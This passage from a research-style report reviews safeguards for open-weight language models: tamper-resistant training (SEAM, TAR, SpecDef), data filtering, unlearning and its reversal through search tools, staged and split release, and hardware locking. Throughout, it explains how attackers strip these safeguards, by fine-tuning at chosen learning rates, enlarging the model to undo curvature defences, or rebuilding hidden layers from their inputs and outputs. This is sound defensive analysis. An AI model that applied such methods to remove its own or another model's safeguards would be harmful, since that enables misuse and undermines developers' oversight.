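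$$\mathcal L_{\text{sd}}(\theta)=\frac{g_a(\theta)\cdot g_b(\theta)}{\|g_a(\theta)\|\,\|g_b(\theta)\|}$$

Its lowest value is $-1$, where the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker's step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_a$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on ordinary text, $\ell_b$, becomes approximately

$$\ell_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\approx \ell_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

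If $g_a\cdot g_b$ is negative, the last term increases the loss, so each step towards harmful answers also reduces the model's general competence.

A short attack might do too little damage, so SEAM adds an unlearning term, $\mathcal L_{\text{ul}}$, which raises the loss on harmful examples and gives the attacker further to go. A third term, $\mathcal L_{\text{up}}$, trains the model to answer harmful requests with refusals. The full objective is

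$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{ul}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{up}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{sd}}(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. To lower $\mathcal L_{\text{sd}}$, the developer must know how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. An exact answer would need a number for every pair of weights. Wang and colleagues estimate it by nudging the weights slightly, computing the gradients again and taking the difference. The gradient-opposition term still roughly triples SEAM's training time.

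SEAM hardly changed Llama-2-7B's performance before any attack. The model's average score on four general tests fell from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent, and it learned harmless tasks about as well as the original did. Honest users may also want to fine-tune it on requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. After such fine-tuning, its general score was 52.4 per cent and it wrongly refused fewer safe requests than before.

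Wang and colleagues attacked the model with 1,000 harmful examples and 250 training steps, at five learning rates. They counted an attack as successful if harmfulness, scored by a classifier, rose above 10 per cent while the general score stayed above 30 per cent. None of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions. The strongest pushed the general score below 30 per cent, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

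The results were less clear-cut when the defender trained on seven categories of harmful content and the attacker used the other seven. Under the mildest attack, the SEAM model reached 11.7 per cent for harmfulness and kept a general score of 49.7, which counts as a success for the attacker under Wang and colleagues' own rule. The undefended model reached 27.1 per cent, so SEAM still helped, and stronger attacks destroyed the SEAM model instead of succeeding.

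"Self-destructive" also overstates the penalty. An attacker who ruins one copy of the weights still has the original file and has lost only one fine-tuning run. The gradients oppose each other at the released weights and perhaps for some distance around them, but not necessarily everywhere. Fine-tuned versions of the undefended model show that some weights are both harmful and capable. SEAM blocks the direct route to such weights, so its value depends on how hard it is to find another route.

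Wang and colleagues tried a few attacks adapted to SEAM, including one that also tried to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and report that it withstood them. They leave a fuller search for such attacks and tests on very large models to later work. TamperBench did not include SEAM. Until someone outside the team attacks SEAM with a wide search, its record resembles TAR's before Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR.

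### Claimed and measured resistance

Designers often claim that their methods resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but in independent tests the resistance lasts several hundred steps at best. Casper and colleagues also report that ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps. Defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

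Tamirisa and colleagues first tested TAR on attacks of up to 5,000 steps. After Qi and colleagues' results, they looked for the cause and found that the data they had used to preserve general ability contained much of the dangerous material. They also found a software fault that made the test attacks present their data only in orders already used to train the defence. They corrected both problems and repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. The defence held for about 500 steps each time, after which the results varied from run to run. The paper now claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

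Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of these methods in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They fine-tuned models treated with each of ten earlier defences, at several learning rates, until the models answered 60 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly or about 510 steps had passed.

| Model | Fewest steps to reach 60% | Result at the attacker's worst learning rate |
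|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | Reached after 93 steps |
| RMU | 23 | Not reached (56%) |
| Circuit breakers | 23 | About 300 steps |
| RepNoise | 30 | Not reached (47%) |
| TAR | 66 | Not reached (31%) |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 126 | Not reached (48%) |

TAR withstood about six or seven times as many steps as a model with no defence, but the undefended model withstood very few. The strongly filtered model lasted longest, at 126 steps, which is consistent with earlier evidence on filtering but far short of the 10,000 steps its designers reported.

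These step counts are most useful for ranking the methods against each other. The undefended model began at 48 per cent, so the attack had to improve it as well, and it did so in 10 steps. That is very little training for learning biology, so the model may have been picking up the style of the questions. The filtered model also finished well above the 43 per cent that its unfiltered twin had scored on the harder multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance*, so the attack did more than restore what the filter had removed. Rosati had also led the design of RepNoise. The team was introducing a new defence of its own, which gave it some reason to want the others to look weak, but it went on to break that defence too.

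### Why the claims shrink

The comparison shows that one cause is testing too few learning rates. At one rate, a model trained with TAR still scored barely above guessing on dangerous knowledge after 510 steps, but at every other rate TAR failed within about 130. A designer who tested only the first rate would have reported a success in good faith, and one who chose a few rates before knowing which mattered could easily have done the same.

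Narrow training is another cause. Casper and colleagues point out that each defence trained against simulated tampering has used only a small class of attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues tested an early version of TAR that had not been trained against one kind of two-stage fine-tuning, and attacks of that kind raised its score on dangerous knowledge to 58.7 per cent. When they added a short version of the same attack to the training set, the score fell to 29.7 per cent, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 per cent.

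Tamirisa and colleagues take this as good news because it means a developer can patch a weakness. With an open-weight model, the developer can do so only before release, and the result also shows that the defence gave little protection against an attack it had not been trained against. The defence held for longer in testing as Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attack used in training from 8 steps to 64. But the developer has to run every simulated step many times during training, while an attacker runs the real steps only once.

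The main reason a few dozen steps of fine-tuning can bring knowledge back is probably that most of these methods hide it without removing it. For circuit breakers, for example, Zou and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones to divert the representations, so the weights behind the harmful answers were still there.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could train against a wider range of tampering, run the defensive training for much longer, or begin it during pretraining. They also suggest studying models that never learned a subject, so that unlearning can aim for those models' internal states instead of noise. They add that there may be a fundamental limit on what training can remove from a finished model. No benchmark has yet compared all the existing kinds of method, so it is too early to tell whether the problem lies in the particular methods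 or in the whole approach.

### Resistance as a number of steps

Rosati and colleagues offer a theory of what these methods can achieve. They define resistance as the number of optimisation steps an attacker needs to fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose without spoiling its original performance. This makes resistance a question of convergence, or how quickly training approaches its goal, which mathematicians have studied for decades.

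A standard result covers any loss without abrupt changes of slope. Gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate is certain to reach a nearly level point within

$$k=\left(\frac{\sigma\,d}{\epsilon}\right)^{2}$$

steps. Here $\sigma$ is a limit on the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope can change as the weights move. $d$ is the distance from the starting weights to a point where training can stop, and $\epsilon$ is how close to level the slope must be. With a better algorithm on a bowl-shaped loss, the number grows only with the square root of $\sigma$, but it still grows.

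A defender could use this in three ways. The first is to surround the model with points where training gets stuck while the loss is still high. Rosati and colleagues reject this because such points are rare in large networks, hard to find, and easy to escape by adding random noise to the training. The second is to increase $d$ by moving the weights far from any harmful solution. Unlearning by running training backwards is an attempt at this, but it has worked badly because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. The remaining option is to change the curvature.

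A loss with only two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows why curvature slows training:

$$\ell(u,v)=\tfrac12\left(\sigma_1u^2+\sigma_2v^2\right),\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2>0$$

It describes a valley with its lowest point at zero. The sides rise steeply in the direction of $u$, where the curvature is $\sigma_1$, and gently in the direction of $v$, where it is $\sigma_2$. The ratio $\kappa=\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ is the condition number. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

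$$u\leftarrow(1-\eta\sigma_1)\,u,\qquad v\leftarrow(1-\eta\sigma_2)\,v$$

If $\eta$ is larger than $2/\sigma_1$, each step overshoots the valley floor by more than the last, and training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate for both. With the safe choice $\eta=1/\sigma_1$, $u$ reaches zero at once, but $v$ shrinks only by a factor of $1-1/\kappa$ per step. To bring $v$ down to a fraction $\epsilon$ of its starting value takes

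$$k=\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{-\ln(1-1/\kappa)}\approx\kappa\ln(1/\epsilon)$$

steps. For 1 per cent of the starting value, that comes to:

| Condition number $\kappa$ | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44 |
| 100 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 4,603 |

If a defender multiplies the steepest curvature by ten and leaves the gentle direction unchanged, the attacker needs about ten times as many steps.

Rosati and colleagues found a way to increase the curvature of the loss without changing the model's answers. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input $x$ by two weights in turn, giving the output $w_1w_2x$. If the defender multiplies $w_1$ by 100 and divides $w_2$ by 100, the output stays the same. But for a loss of $\tfrac12(w_1w_2x-y)^2$, where $y$ is the right answer, the curvature in the direction of $w_2$ is $w_1^2x^2$, which becomes 10,000 times larger. Their method, SpecDef, does something similar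 to selected layers of a real network and adds a layer after each to cancel the effect on the output.

The defence works well against ordinary fine-tuning. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model that had unlearned dangerous biology, a strong enough setting made training diverge within about 10 to 20 steps at every learning rate tested. The defence did the same on the 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss, where applying it to ten layers takes less than 15 seconds. It changed benchmark scores by a point or less. Three more advanced training algorithms that take some account of curvature also failed once the setting was high enough.

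### What slower training can and cannot guarantee

The formula for $k$ gives a number of steps that is always enough, but a particular attack on a particular model may need fewer. In the valley, the count is exact only for plain gradient descent on those two weights as they stand. This sort of guarantee therefore covers people who train the model in the usual ways and don't look for a way round the defence.

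An attacker who looks for a way around the defence has an obvious one, because the defended model computes the same function as the original and can be rewritten in a form that trains at normal speed. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the defence can reach such a form by making the model larger. If the defence has raised the largest scaling factor in the weights to $M$, a model $k$ times as large can bring it down to $M^{1/k}$. With $M$ at one million, a model six times as large brings it down to 10. The defender can raise $M$ tenfold with almost no effort, but the attacker can keep the factor at 10 by adding one more multiple of the original model's size.

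In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights, overcoming three increasingly strong settings of the defense required models roughly 4, 6 and 10 times as large as the defended one. At the strongest setting, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Increases like these would be a serious nuisance on a frontier model, but anyone who could already afford to fine-tune one might well be able to afford the extra computing.

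The result applies beyond SpecDef. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network and its data, Rosati and colleagues show that a defender can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and that an attacker can undo those changes. They conclude that no method based on slowing convergence can give security against a capable attacker, and that methods that flatten the loss instead are even easier to defeat.

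They apply this to every method that works by lengthening harmful training, which seems too broad. The proof is about curvature, while the case against increasing the distance $d$ rests on the observation that pretrained models are already close to most solutions. A model that was never trained on a subject may not be close to the solutions for that subject, so the theorem adds little to what the experiments showed about data filtering. The argument also fits SEAM poorly, because SEAM is designed to make harmful training produce a useless model, not just to slow it down.

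Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety setting, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from a security setting, where somebody is. A hospital fine-tuning a model on its notes uses standard software and common settings, and will probably pick another model if training fails. It has no reason to study the defence, so a guarantee about standard training is enough. An attacker will study the defence and change the training method until something works, and the guarantee doesn't cover those changes. A defence guaranteed to withstand a given number of training steps can therefore give strong protection in the safety setting but almost none in the security setting.

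Even as protection against accidents, SpecDef has a serious drawback, because it blocks fine-tuning on any data. It would keep the hospital from weakening the refusals by mistake, but also from adapting the model. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will slow training only on particular kinds of data. TAR and SEAM already attempt this, but without any guarantee.

### Whether a higher cost is worth having

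Defenders of this research reasonably reply to these failures that safeguards don't have to be unbreakable. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get round tamper resistance, and present it as one measure among several that raises attackers' initial costs. They also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer whose safeguards anyone can remove in minutes may be failing in that duty. A court might look more favorably on a developer who had used the best method available, even if someone later defeated it.

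This increase adds little to the cost of an attack, however. The attack on *Deep Ignorance* cost about two thirds of a cent per step. At that rate, the 500 steps that TAR reliably withstands would cost around $3.40, or ten times as much on a model ten times the size. A defence would have to hold for about 1.5 million steps to make a single run cost $10,000. These figures are rough because steps differ in size from one test to another, but no plausible correction would make several hundred steps a financial obstacle.

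The skill an attack requires could be a better barrier. An attacker who has to try many settings, recognise a failed run and adapt the method needs more knowledge than one who follows instructions. Rosati and colleagues expect these defences to deter people with little skill and few resources, but not to stop a state weapons programme. The barrier lasts only until someone competent publishes a modified copy, and AI agents that can run experiments may lower it before then.

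Tamper resistance can also hinder attackers only up to a point, because they can switch to the best unprotected model. It is therefore most useful when the protected model is clearly ahead of other open models, or when most leading developers adopt it.

A loss of 10.6 points of general knowledge permanently affects every honest user, and in return each attacker who starts from scratch must spend a few dollars and go to some trouble. This is a poor tradeoff, and a developer competing with others would be unlikely to accept it. SEAM's loss of less than a point is easy to accept if its results hold up. The loss from circuit breakers is also easy to accept, and they at least make prompt attacks harder for people who never touch the weights.

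The case for making weights harder to modify is therefore strongest for accidents and casual misuse, where a modest barrier can be enough and nobody is searching for a way past it. To deter determined attackers, a defence would have to add substantial expense or require rare skill, and none has yet been shown to do so in independent tests. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model should assume that such attackers can remove any of these safeguards. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking for security outside training, in hardware that runs only approved models or in encryption that limits what a holder of the weights can compute. Both would make models less open by restricting what people can do with them.

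## Information supplied at use, and skills with two uses

Even a safeguard that nobody could remove from the weights would leave two problems. Users can supply information the model never learned by giving it documents or connecting it to a search engine. Honest users also need some of the same skills that make a model dangerous, so a developer who removes those skills takes them away from everyone.

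### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in the collection of biology papers that had supplied their filter's keywords. They asked for questions with one correct answer that experts would already know. Non-experts were supposed to find each question hard without the abstract and trivial after reading it.

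Each model was tested in two ways. The closed-book prompt contained only the question, and the open-book prompt also contained the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered model scored close to random guessing on the closed-book test, but did nearly as well on the open-book test as the model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine information in the prompt with knowledge from training.

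In the open-book test, every prompt contained the right passage, with nothing misleading or contradictory beside it, and the answer was in a single abstract. The result is good evidence that a filtered model can understand a passage on the subject removed from its training data, but much weaker evidence that it could find the passage itself or combine many such passages into a workable plan.

### Circuit breaking and its removal

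Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, wherever the information comes from, so it might work where filtering cannot. O'Brien and colleagues added it to their filtered models. In some cases they also used latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist unwanted behaviour when its internal activations are disturbed to provoke it. The resulting models resisted answering the biology questions correctly even with the abstract in the prompt.

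Combining filtering with circuit breaking also helped on tests without documents, with little loss of general performance. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, which lists scores for the whole family of models, circuit breaking lowered the weakly filtered model's score on the harder multiple-choice questions from 34.0 to 25.5 per cent, about the level of guessing. Its average on four general tests fell from 57.9 to 56.5 per cent. Circuit breaking also made the filtered models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples.

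But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test. The attacker's cheapest route explains why the combination is weaker than it looks:

$$C=\min\left(C_{\text{train}},\;C_{\text{unblock}}+C_{\text{find}}\right)$$

$C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training the missing knowledge back into the weights, $C_{\text{unblock}}$ is the cost of removing whatever stops the model from using a supplied document, and $C_{\text{find}}$ is the cost of finding that document. A better filter raises only $C_{\text{train}}$. Circuit breaking raises $C_{\text{unblock}}$ only slightly, since fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid it in the same study. Supplying a document also takes far less material than retraining, since an attacker with one question may need only one paper.

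O'Brien and colleagues partly defend filtering on the grounds that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little. This argument is persuasive for a fact stated in one abstract, but less so for work that requires reading hundreds of papers, judging which to trust and adapting their methods to the equipment at hand. A capable model might do that work much better than a novice with a search engine. Filtering may still protect information that is hard to find or that nobody has written down clearly.

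A company could make use of the same ability by keeping a filtered model closed and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for customers it has vetted. With open weights, anyone can attach their own database.

### Unlearned models with real search tools

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (August 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave models tools to operate instead of the perfect passage. They made small open-weight models unlearn facts about 100 famous people, then questioned them with and without tools such as web search and document retrieval. The study used unlearning rather than filtering, and the facts were harmless.

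They tried four unlearning methods on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the text it should forget. Rejection tuning trains it to decline or say that it doesn't know. DPO trains it to prefer a replacement answer to the original, and NPO trains it only to avoid the original. The scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's reply, so a lower score means more forgetting. The last column gives results after a further training stage that Chen and colleagues designed to stop models from looking up what they had unlearned.

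| Unlearning method | Without tools | With tools | With tools, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 74.6 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 61.1 | 51.6 |
| DPO | 51.1 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Rejection tuning | 42.9 | 67.5 | 52.2 |
| NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |

With tools, every unlearned model scored higher than the original model had without them. Unlearning also generally made the models call their tools more often on the forgotten subjects. Models that cannot answer from memory may search more, which would help them recover the information that unlearning was meant to remove.

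However, the unlearning was shallow, and the models still had much of the knowledge in their weights. In a second experiment, on facts from the Harry Potter books, unlearning came closer to removing the knowledge. NPO cut the same model's score from 37.9 to 9.7. With tools, the unlearned model scored 29.8 and the original 43.3, so unlearning still had some effect. On another Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the unlearned model scored 32.9 with tools and the original 34.9, so almost none of the effect remained.

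The further training used reinforcement learning in a simulated environment with search tools. The model lost points for looking up a forgotten subject, lost more for revealing the answer, and gained points for using tools properly on other subjects. This reduced the NPO model's score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5. Its score on related facts it was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8.

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses the prompts and tools but does not retrain the model, which is a weak assumption for open weights. Their method trains the model to be reluctant to search and to repeat what it finds. This reluctance is a propensity, like refusal, so fine-tuning would probably remove it with little effort. The method might still be useful to companies that build products on an open model and have no wish to remove the safeguard.

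### What nobody has measured

Both experiments used short questions, so neither tested whether a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search tool can match one that has it on a long, realistic task, such as planning a series of experiments and working out why one of them failed. No published study seems to have made that comparison with a filtered model, although the practical value of filtering depends heavily on the result.

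One reason to expect a gap is that a filtered model might have the same difficulties as someone new to a field, who often doesn't know what to search for, cannot tell a sound paper from a poor one, and misses mistakes that an expert would see at once. But a strong model has general scientific knowledge and can read far more than a person, which might make up for most of what the filter removed.

Rathi and Radford's results hint that a model with too little knowledge of a subject could struggle to understand text about it. Their filtered models repeated medical terms from a question but almost always used them wrongly, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A model that confused might gain little from a medical paper. However, the models answered without documents and had only 1.8 billion weights. An open-book test of a larger model trained with medical tokens blanked out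 would show whether this kind of filtering makes supplied documents less useful.

Testing the published *Deep Ignorance* models as they are would not answer this question. EleutherAI warns that they are raw models that do not follow instructions and often produce repetitive text, and it suggests training them further as future work. Even with that training, the unfiltered model may be too weak for long tasks. If both the filtered and unfiltered models failed, the comparison would provide no evidence about the effect of filtering.

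A useful trial would take a stronger pair of models, identical except for the filter, and have novices attempt a harmless task from the filtered field. All of them could use a search engine. One group would have no model, one would have the knowledgeable model and one the filtered model. If their average scores are $P$, $K$ and $F$, and the knowledgeable model helps at all, the share of its help that survives filtering is

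$$R=\frac{F-P}{K-P}$$

With invented scores of 30, 70 and 60, $R$ would be 0.75, so three quarters of the help would survive. A value near 0 would support O'Brien and colleagues' argument that the search engine provides most of the help. A value near 1 would mean that filtering gives almost no protection against anyone with an internet connection.

Nobody yet knows how to prevent an open-weight model from using a supplied document. No safeguard in the weights can guarantee this absolutely, but nobody has shown that a limited guarantee is impossible. The trade-offs it would require are unknown because no candidate has survived long enough to measure them. This assessment would change if a model could read ordinary biology normally but still failed the open-book test after outsiders had fine-tuned it for thousands of steps. The problem would remain, but matter much less, if $R$ were low on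 realistic tasks.

### Why offence and defence share a skill

Retrieval defeats a filter that has worked. In cybersecurity, the difficulty is deciding what to filter out in the first place.

Suppose a program copies user input into a 100-character space in memory without checking the input's length. A longer input overwrites whatever is stored next to that space, which may let an attacker take control of the program. Noticing the missing check in the code takes the same skill whether the reader is a defender who will add the check or an attacker who will exploit the flaw.

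Attackers and defenders still share some skills after a flaw is found. Defenders often write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious or to check that a repair has closed it. Skills such as hiding inside a victim's network for months are more useful to attackers, though companies also pay specialists to imitate intruders. A filter aimed at these later stages might therefore hinder defenders less than one aimed at finding flaws, but it would not stop attackers from using the model to find flaws.

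*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case against removing such skills. The paper is about unlearning, but most of its reasoning also applies to filtering. It first distinguishes knowledge from capabilities. A developer can sometimes point to the documents that contain a fact. But a capability arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, so there may be no set of documents whose removal would eliminate only that capability.

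A model might therefore rebuild what the developer removed. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reconstructs security exploits from basic programming concepts. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove those concepts too, and then the model could not program. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly argues that removing all high-school chemistry to rule out dangerous inferences would probably be overbroad.

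Barez and colleagues also argue that some knowledge is dangerous only when certain people have it. People repairing a vulnerability need a detailed account of it, but that account would also help people who want to exploit it. It makes sense to control who gets access to such knowledge, and the researchers suggest looking for unlearning methods that depend on context. But someone who runs an open-weight model supplies all of its context and can claim to be anyone.

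Finally, they argue that filtering hacking out of a model's training data can make the model less safe. A model that doesn't understand vulnerabilities may fail to recognise them in new situations, including in code it writes for users. Anyone with a filtered and an unfiltered model could test this by giving both the same programming tasks and counting the vulnerabilities in their code.

In medicine, Rathi and Radford similarly found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model like that could learn to refuse the whole field but would struggle to refuse only the dangerous part. In cybersecurity, refusing the whole field would also mean refusing to help defenders.

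### How strong the case is

Barez and colleagues did not test their argument with an experiment on hacking. They published it in January 2025, before *Deep Ignorance*, whose results on biology count against the argument's broadest form. The filtered models did not reconstruct the missing virology from the biology they had kept, at least at 6.9 billion weights. Reconstruction is therefore not inevitable, though it becomes more plausible as models improve.

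Hacking is probably a harder case than virology. Much of the dangerous part of virology consists of specific findings about particular organisms, while finding software flaws relies mainly on reading code closely and reasoning about what it does. Developers now train models intensively to do both. A shortage of data might slow someone retraining a filtered model on biology, but it would be less of an obstacle for hacking, since practice puzzles and records of past flaws are public and plentiful. A model can also learn from its own attempts, because a computer can check whether an exploit worked.

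Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit dangerous capabilities that are closely intertwined with beneficial ones, as offensive hacking is with defensive cybersecurity. Existing experiments come close to this question but don't answer it. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity text from small models, but they measured how well the models predicted such text, not whether they could find a security flaw.

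Rathi and Radford's method could test whether the skills of exploiting and repairing software flaws can be separated. They trained models with 521 million weights, using filters that removed 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens, and plotted the damage to the models' performance in medicine against the damage in biology. Filtering individual tokens could damage medicine as much as filtering whole documents while damaging biology less, so better tools can separate neighbouring subjects more cleanly. The same plot for cybersecurity would have success at exploiting flaws on one axis and at finding and repairing them on the other. If a filter cut the first by 60 per cent and the second by 5 per cent, the skills would be largely separable. If both fell together however the developer set the filter, Barez and colleagues would be right about cybersecurity, the case that matters most.

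### Hugging Face's investigation

Losing these skills can hinder defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its own systems when a closed model's guardrails blocked the work, and the company turned to an open-weight model instead.

Investigating a break-in means examining the attacker's code and working out what it was meant to do. A guardrail that classifies requests by their content will have trouble distinguishing this from preparing an attack. In this case, a restriction on the closed model's use stopped the investigators, so the model itself may well have had the necessary skill. An open-weight model without that restriction could do the work instead. If developers had filtered the skill out of every open model, the investigators would have had to persuade the closed provider to make an exception, find another provider or do without, when they needed to act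 quickly.

One incident cannot show how often this happens or how much the open model contributed. It also doesn't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers, because the model that helped Hugging Face was available to attackers too. Defenders can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, but attackers need only one flaw that somebody has been slow to repair. The balance therefore depends partly on how quickly organisations fix the flaws they find, which cannot be measured by testing a model.

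The incident does undermine the idea that filtering out hacking skill would do little harm to honest users. If the provider of a closed model blocks a legitimate investigator, it can correct the mistake by granting access. A developer that filters the skill out of an open model would have to release another model to restore it, and the people who most need the skill may be in the middle of an emergency.

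### Three different verdicts on dual-use skill

An open-weight model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, as long as both ask it to do the same thing. Better filters or training methods will not change this, because the problem comes from the task itself. It would change only if defenders did not need the model to find flaws, for example if it could rewrite a whole program in a safer form without identifying any particular flaw. Even then, an attacker who obtained both versions could compare them to see what had changed.

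Removing the whole skill may be technically possible, but the losses in usefulness and software security, rather than the computing required, seem too great to accept. That judgement rests on argument and a single incident. It would weaken if a filtered model wrote code as securely as an unfiltered one, or if specialised closed tools meant defenders no longer needed open models.

Researchers have not worked out how to remove only the skills that mainly serve attackers, and they have barely tested the idea. Tencent's Hy4 was trained without material on breaking into systems. Once its weights are public, testers could get some evidence by measuring both its offensive and defensive skills.

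## Partial and staged release

Until Tencent publishes Hy4's weights, it can still retrain the model, limit who uses it or keep the weights private, depending on what it learns. In a staged release, a developer plans for this period by widening access step by step, watching what happens, and publishing the weights last because that can't be undone.

### Between closed and open

A developer can pause at several points between a closed model and a public download.

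| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted preview | What people ask for, and which requests get past the filters | All access |
| Fine-tuning service | What people train the model to do, and how that affects its safeguards | All access |
| Sandbox | What researchers find in experiments without handling the raw weights | All access |
| Vetted downloads | What outsiders find with full control of the weights | Future downloads only |
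| Public download | What users choose to report | Future downloads only |

Özcan and colleagues recommend vetted downloads for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Their examples are dbGaP and the UK Biobank, biomedical databases that admit only approved researchers and hold them to security standards. But a single careless or dishonest recipient can make the model public. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) point out that one of Meta's Llama models leaked even though users had to accept terms to get it.

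A fine-tuning service comes closest to showing what people will do with the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer using one to prepare for release would usually leave the training data unrestricted to see realistic misuse, and that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their data. This seems too hopeful, because someone planning serious harm who expects the weights in three months can wait for them and leave no record with the developer.

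A preview without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a share $p$ of users would attempt serious misuse, the chance of seeing no attempt among $n$ users is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p\approx 3/n$. A preview with 10,000 users and no incidents therefore cannot rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300 people among a million later users. Even this estimate assumes that the developer would notice every attempt and that preview users resemble later ones. Previews are better at revealing common faults, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, than rare and deliberate misuse.

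Staged release at least seems commercially workable. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, and Tencent is doing the same with Hy4. A paid preview brings in money while outsiders test the model, which makes the delay easier for the developer to accept.

### Split inference

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, changes it and passes it on. In split inference, the user's machine runs some of the layers and a server runs the rest, so a developer could publish some layers and keep the others private.

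Most research on splitting has other aims, such as fitting large models onto small devices or hiding the user's text from the server. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built a working system for privacy. It runs the first two and last two layers of Mistral 7B on the user's machine and the 28 layers between them on a rented server. In a partial release, the developer would publish the outer four layers and keep the 28. Each new token then takes five steps:

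1. The user's machine converts the latest token into 4,096 numbers and runs them through the first two layers.
2. It sends the result, about 8 kilobytes, to the server.
3. The server runs its 28 layers, drawing on what it stored for earlier tokens.
4. It sends back another 8 kilobytes.
5. The user's machine runs the last two layers and picks the next token.

The model needs each token before it can start on the next, so every token costs a round trip. For $n$ tokens, a round-trip time $r$ and a processing time $c$ per token, the total is

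$$T=n(r+c)$$

When each token requires an 80-millisecond round trip, network delay alone adds 80 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. Cunningham measured 10.9 tokens a second on such a link, or about 92 seconds for the whole answer. Only 16 megabytes of data are transferred, so a closer server would help more than extra bandwidth. Guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one trip raised the speed to between 13 and 17 tokens a second, cutting the wait to roughly 60 to 75 seconds. A hosted model avoids most of this delay because it generates the whole answer on the server.

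It is much less clear whether the hidden layers would stay hidden. Privacy research studies the opposite leak, from the user to the server. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) reconstructs a user's input from the numbers that reach the server. In Cunningham's tests, an attacker on the server recovered about 59 per cent of the user's tokens when two layers were kept local, and 35 per cent when eight were. A developer that had published the user's layers would probably recover more, since Cunningham's privacy argument assumes the server does not have them. The developer could use this leak to monitor for misuse, but users would not get the privacy of a model that runs entirely on their own machines.

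In the other direction, the user sees everything that enters and leaves the hidden block. Suppose the server hid one linear layer that multiplies $d$ numbers by a $d\times d$ table of weights. Each token gives the user $d$ equations, so about $d$ tokens determine all $d^2$ weights. With $d=4{,}096$, four long answers would be enough. Real layers are nonlinear, but shallow ones offer little more protection. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a system whose user sees the values at every nonlinear step, and concludes that ordinary regression could recover the weights between those steps. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the complete final layer of commercial models through their public interfaces.

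Mistral's 28 middle layers hold about 6 billion weights. By the same count, 1.5 million tokens would supply that many numbers, so a shortage of information would not protect the layers for long. Their protection has to come from the difficulty of solving the equations, which could be as hard as training the layers again or much easier. An attacker also needs only substitute weights that do the same job, not the originals. Casper and colleagues report that attackers easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. It is not well understood how the difficulty of reconstruction grows with the model's size, the share that is hidden and the position of the split.

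Researchers could measure this now on any open-weight model by hiding 1, 4, 16 or more layers, giving testers a fixed budget to replace them, and comparing the rebuilt model with the original. The result would be a curve showing how the cost of rebuilding changes with the number of hidden layers. Like tampering evaluation scores, it would cover only the attacks the testers tried.

### Hardware locking

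A hardware lock ties a model to particular chips. The strongest kind relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs programs the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites a 2024 playbook from the research organisation RAND that recommends decrypting weights only inside such an environment, and only after the environment has been checked.

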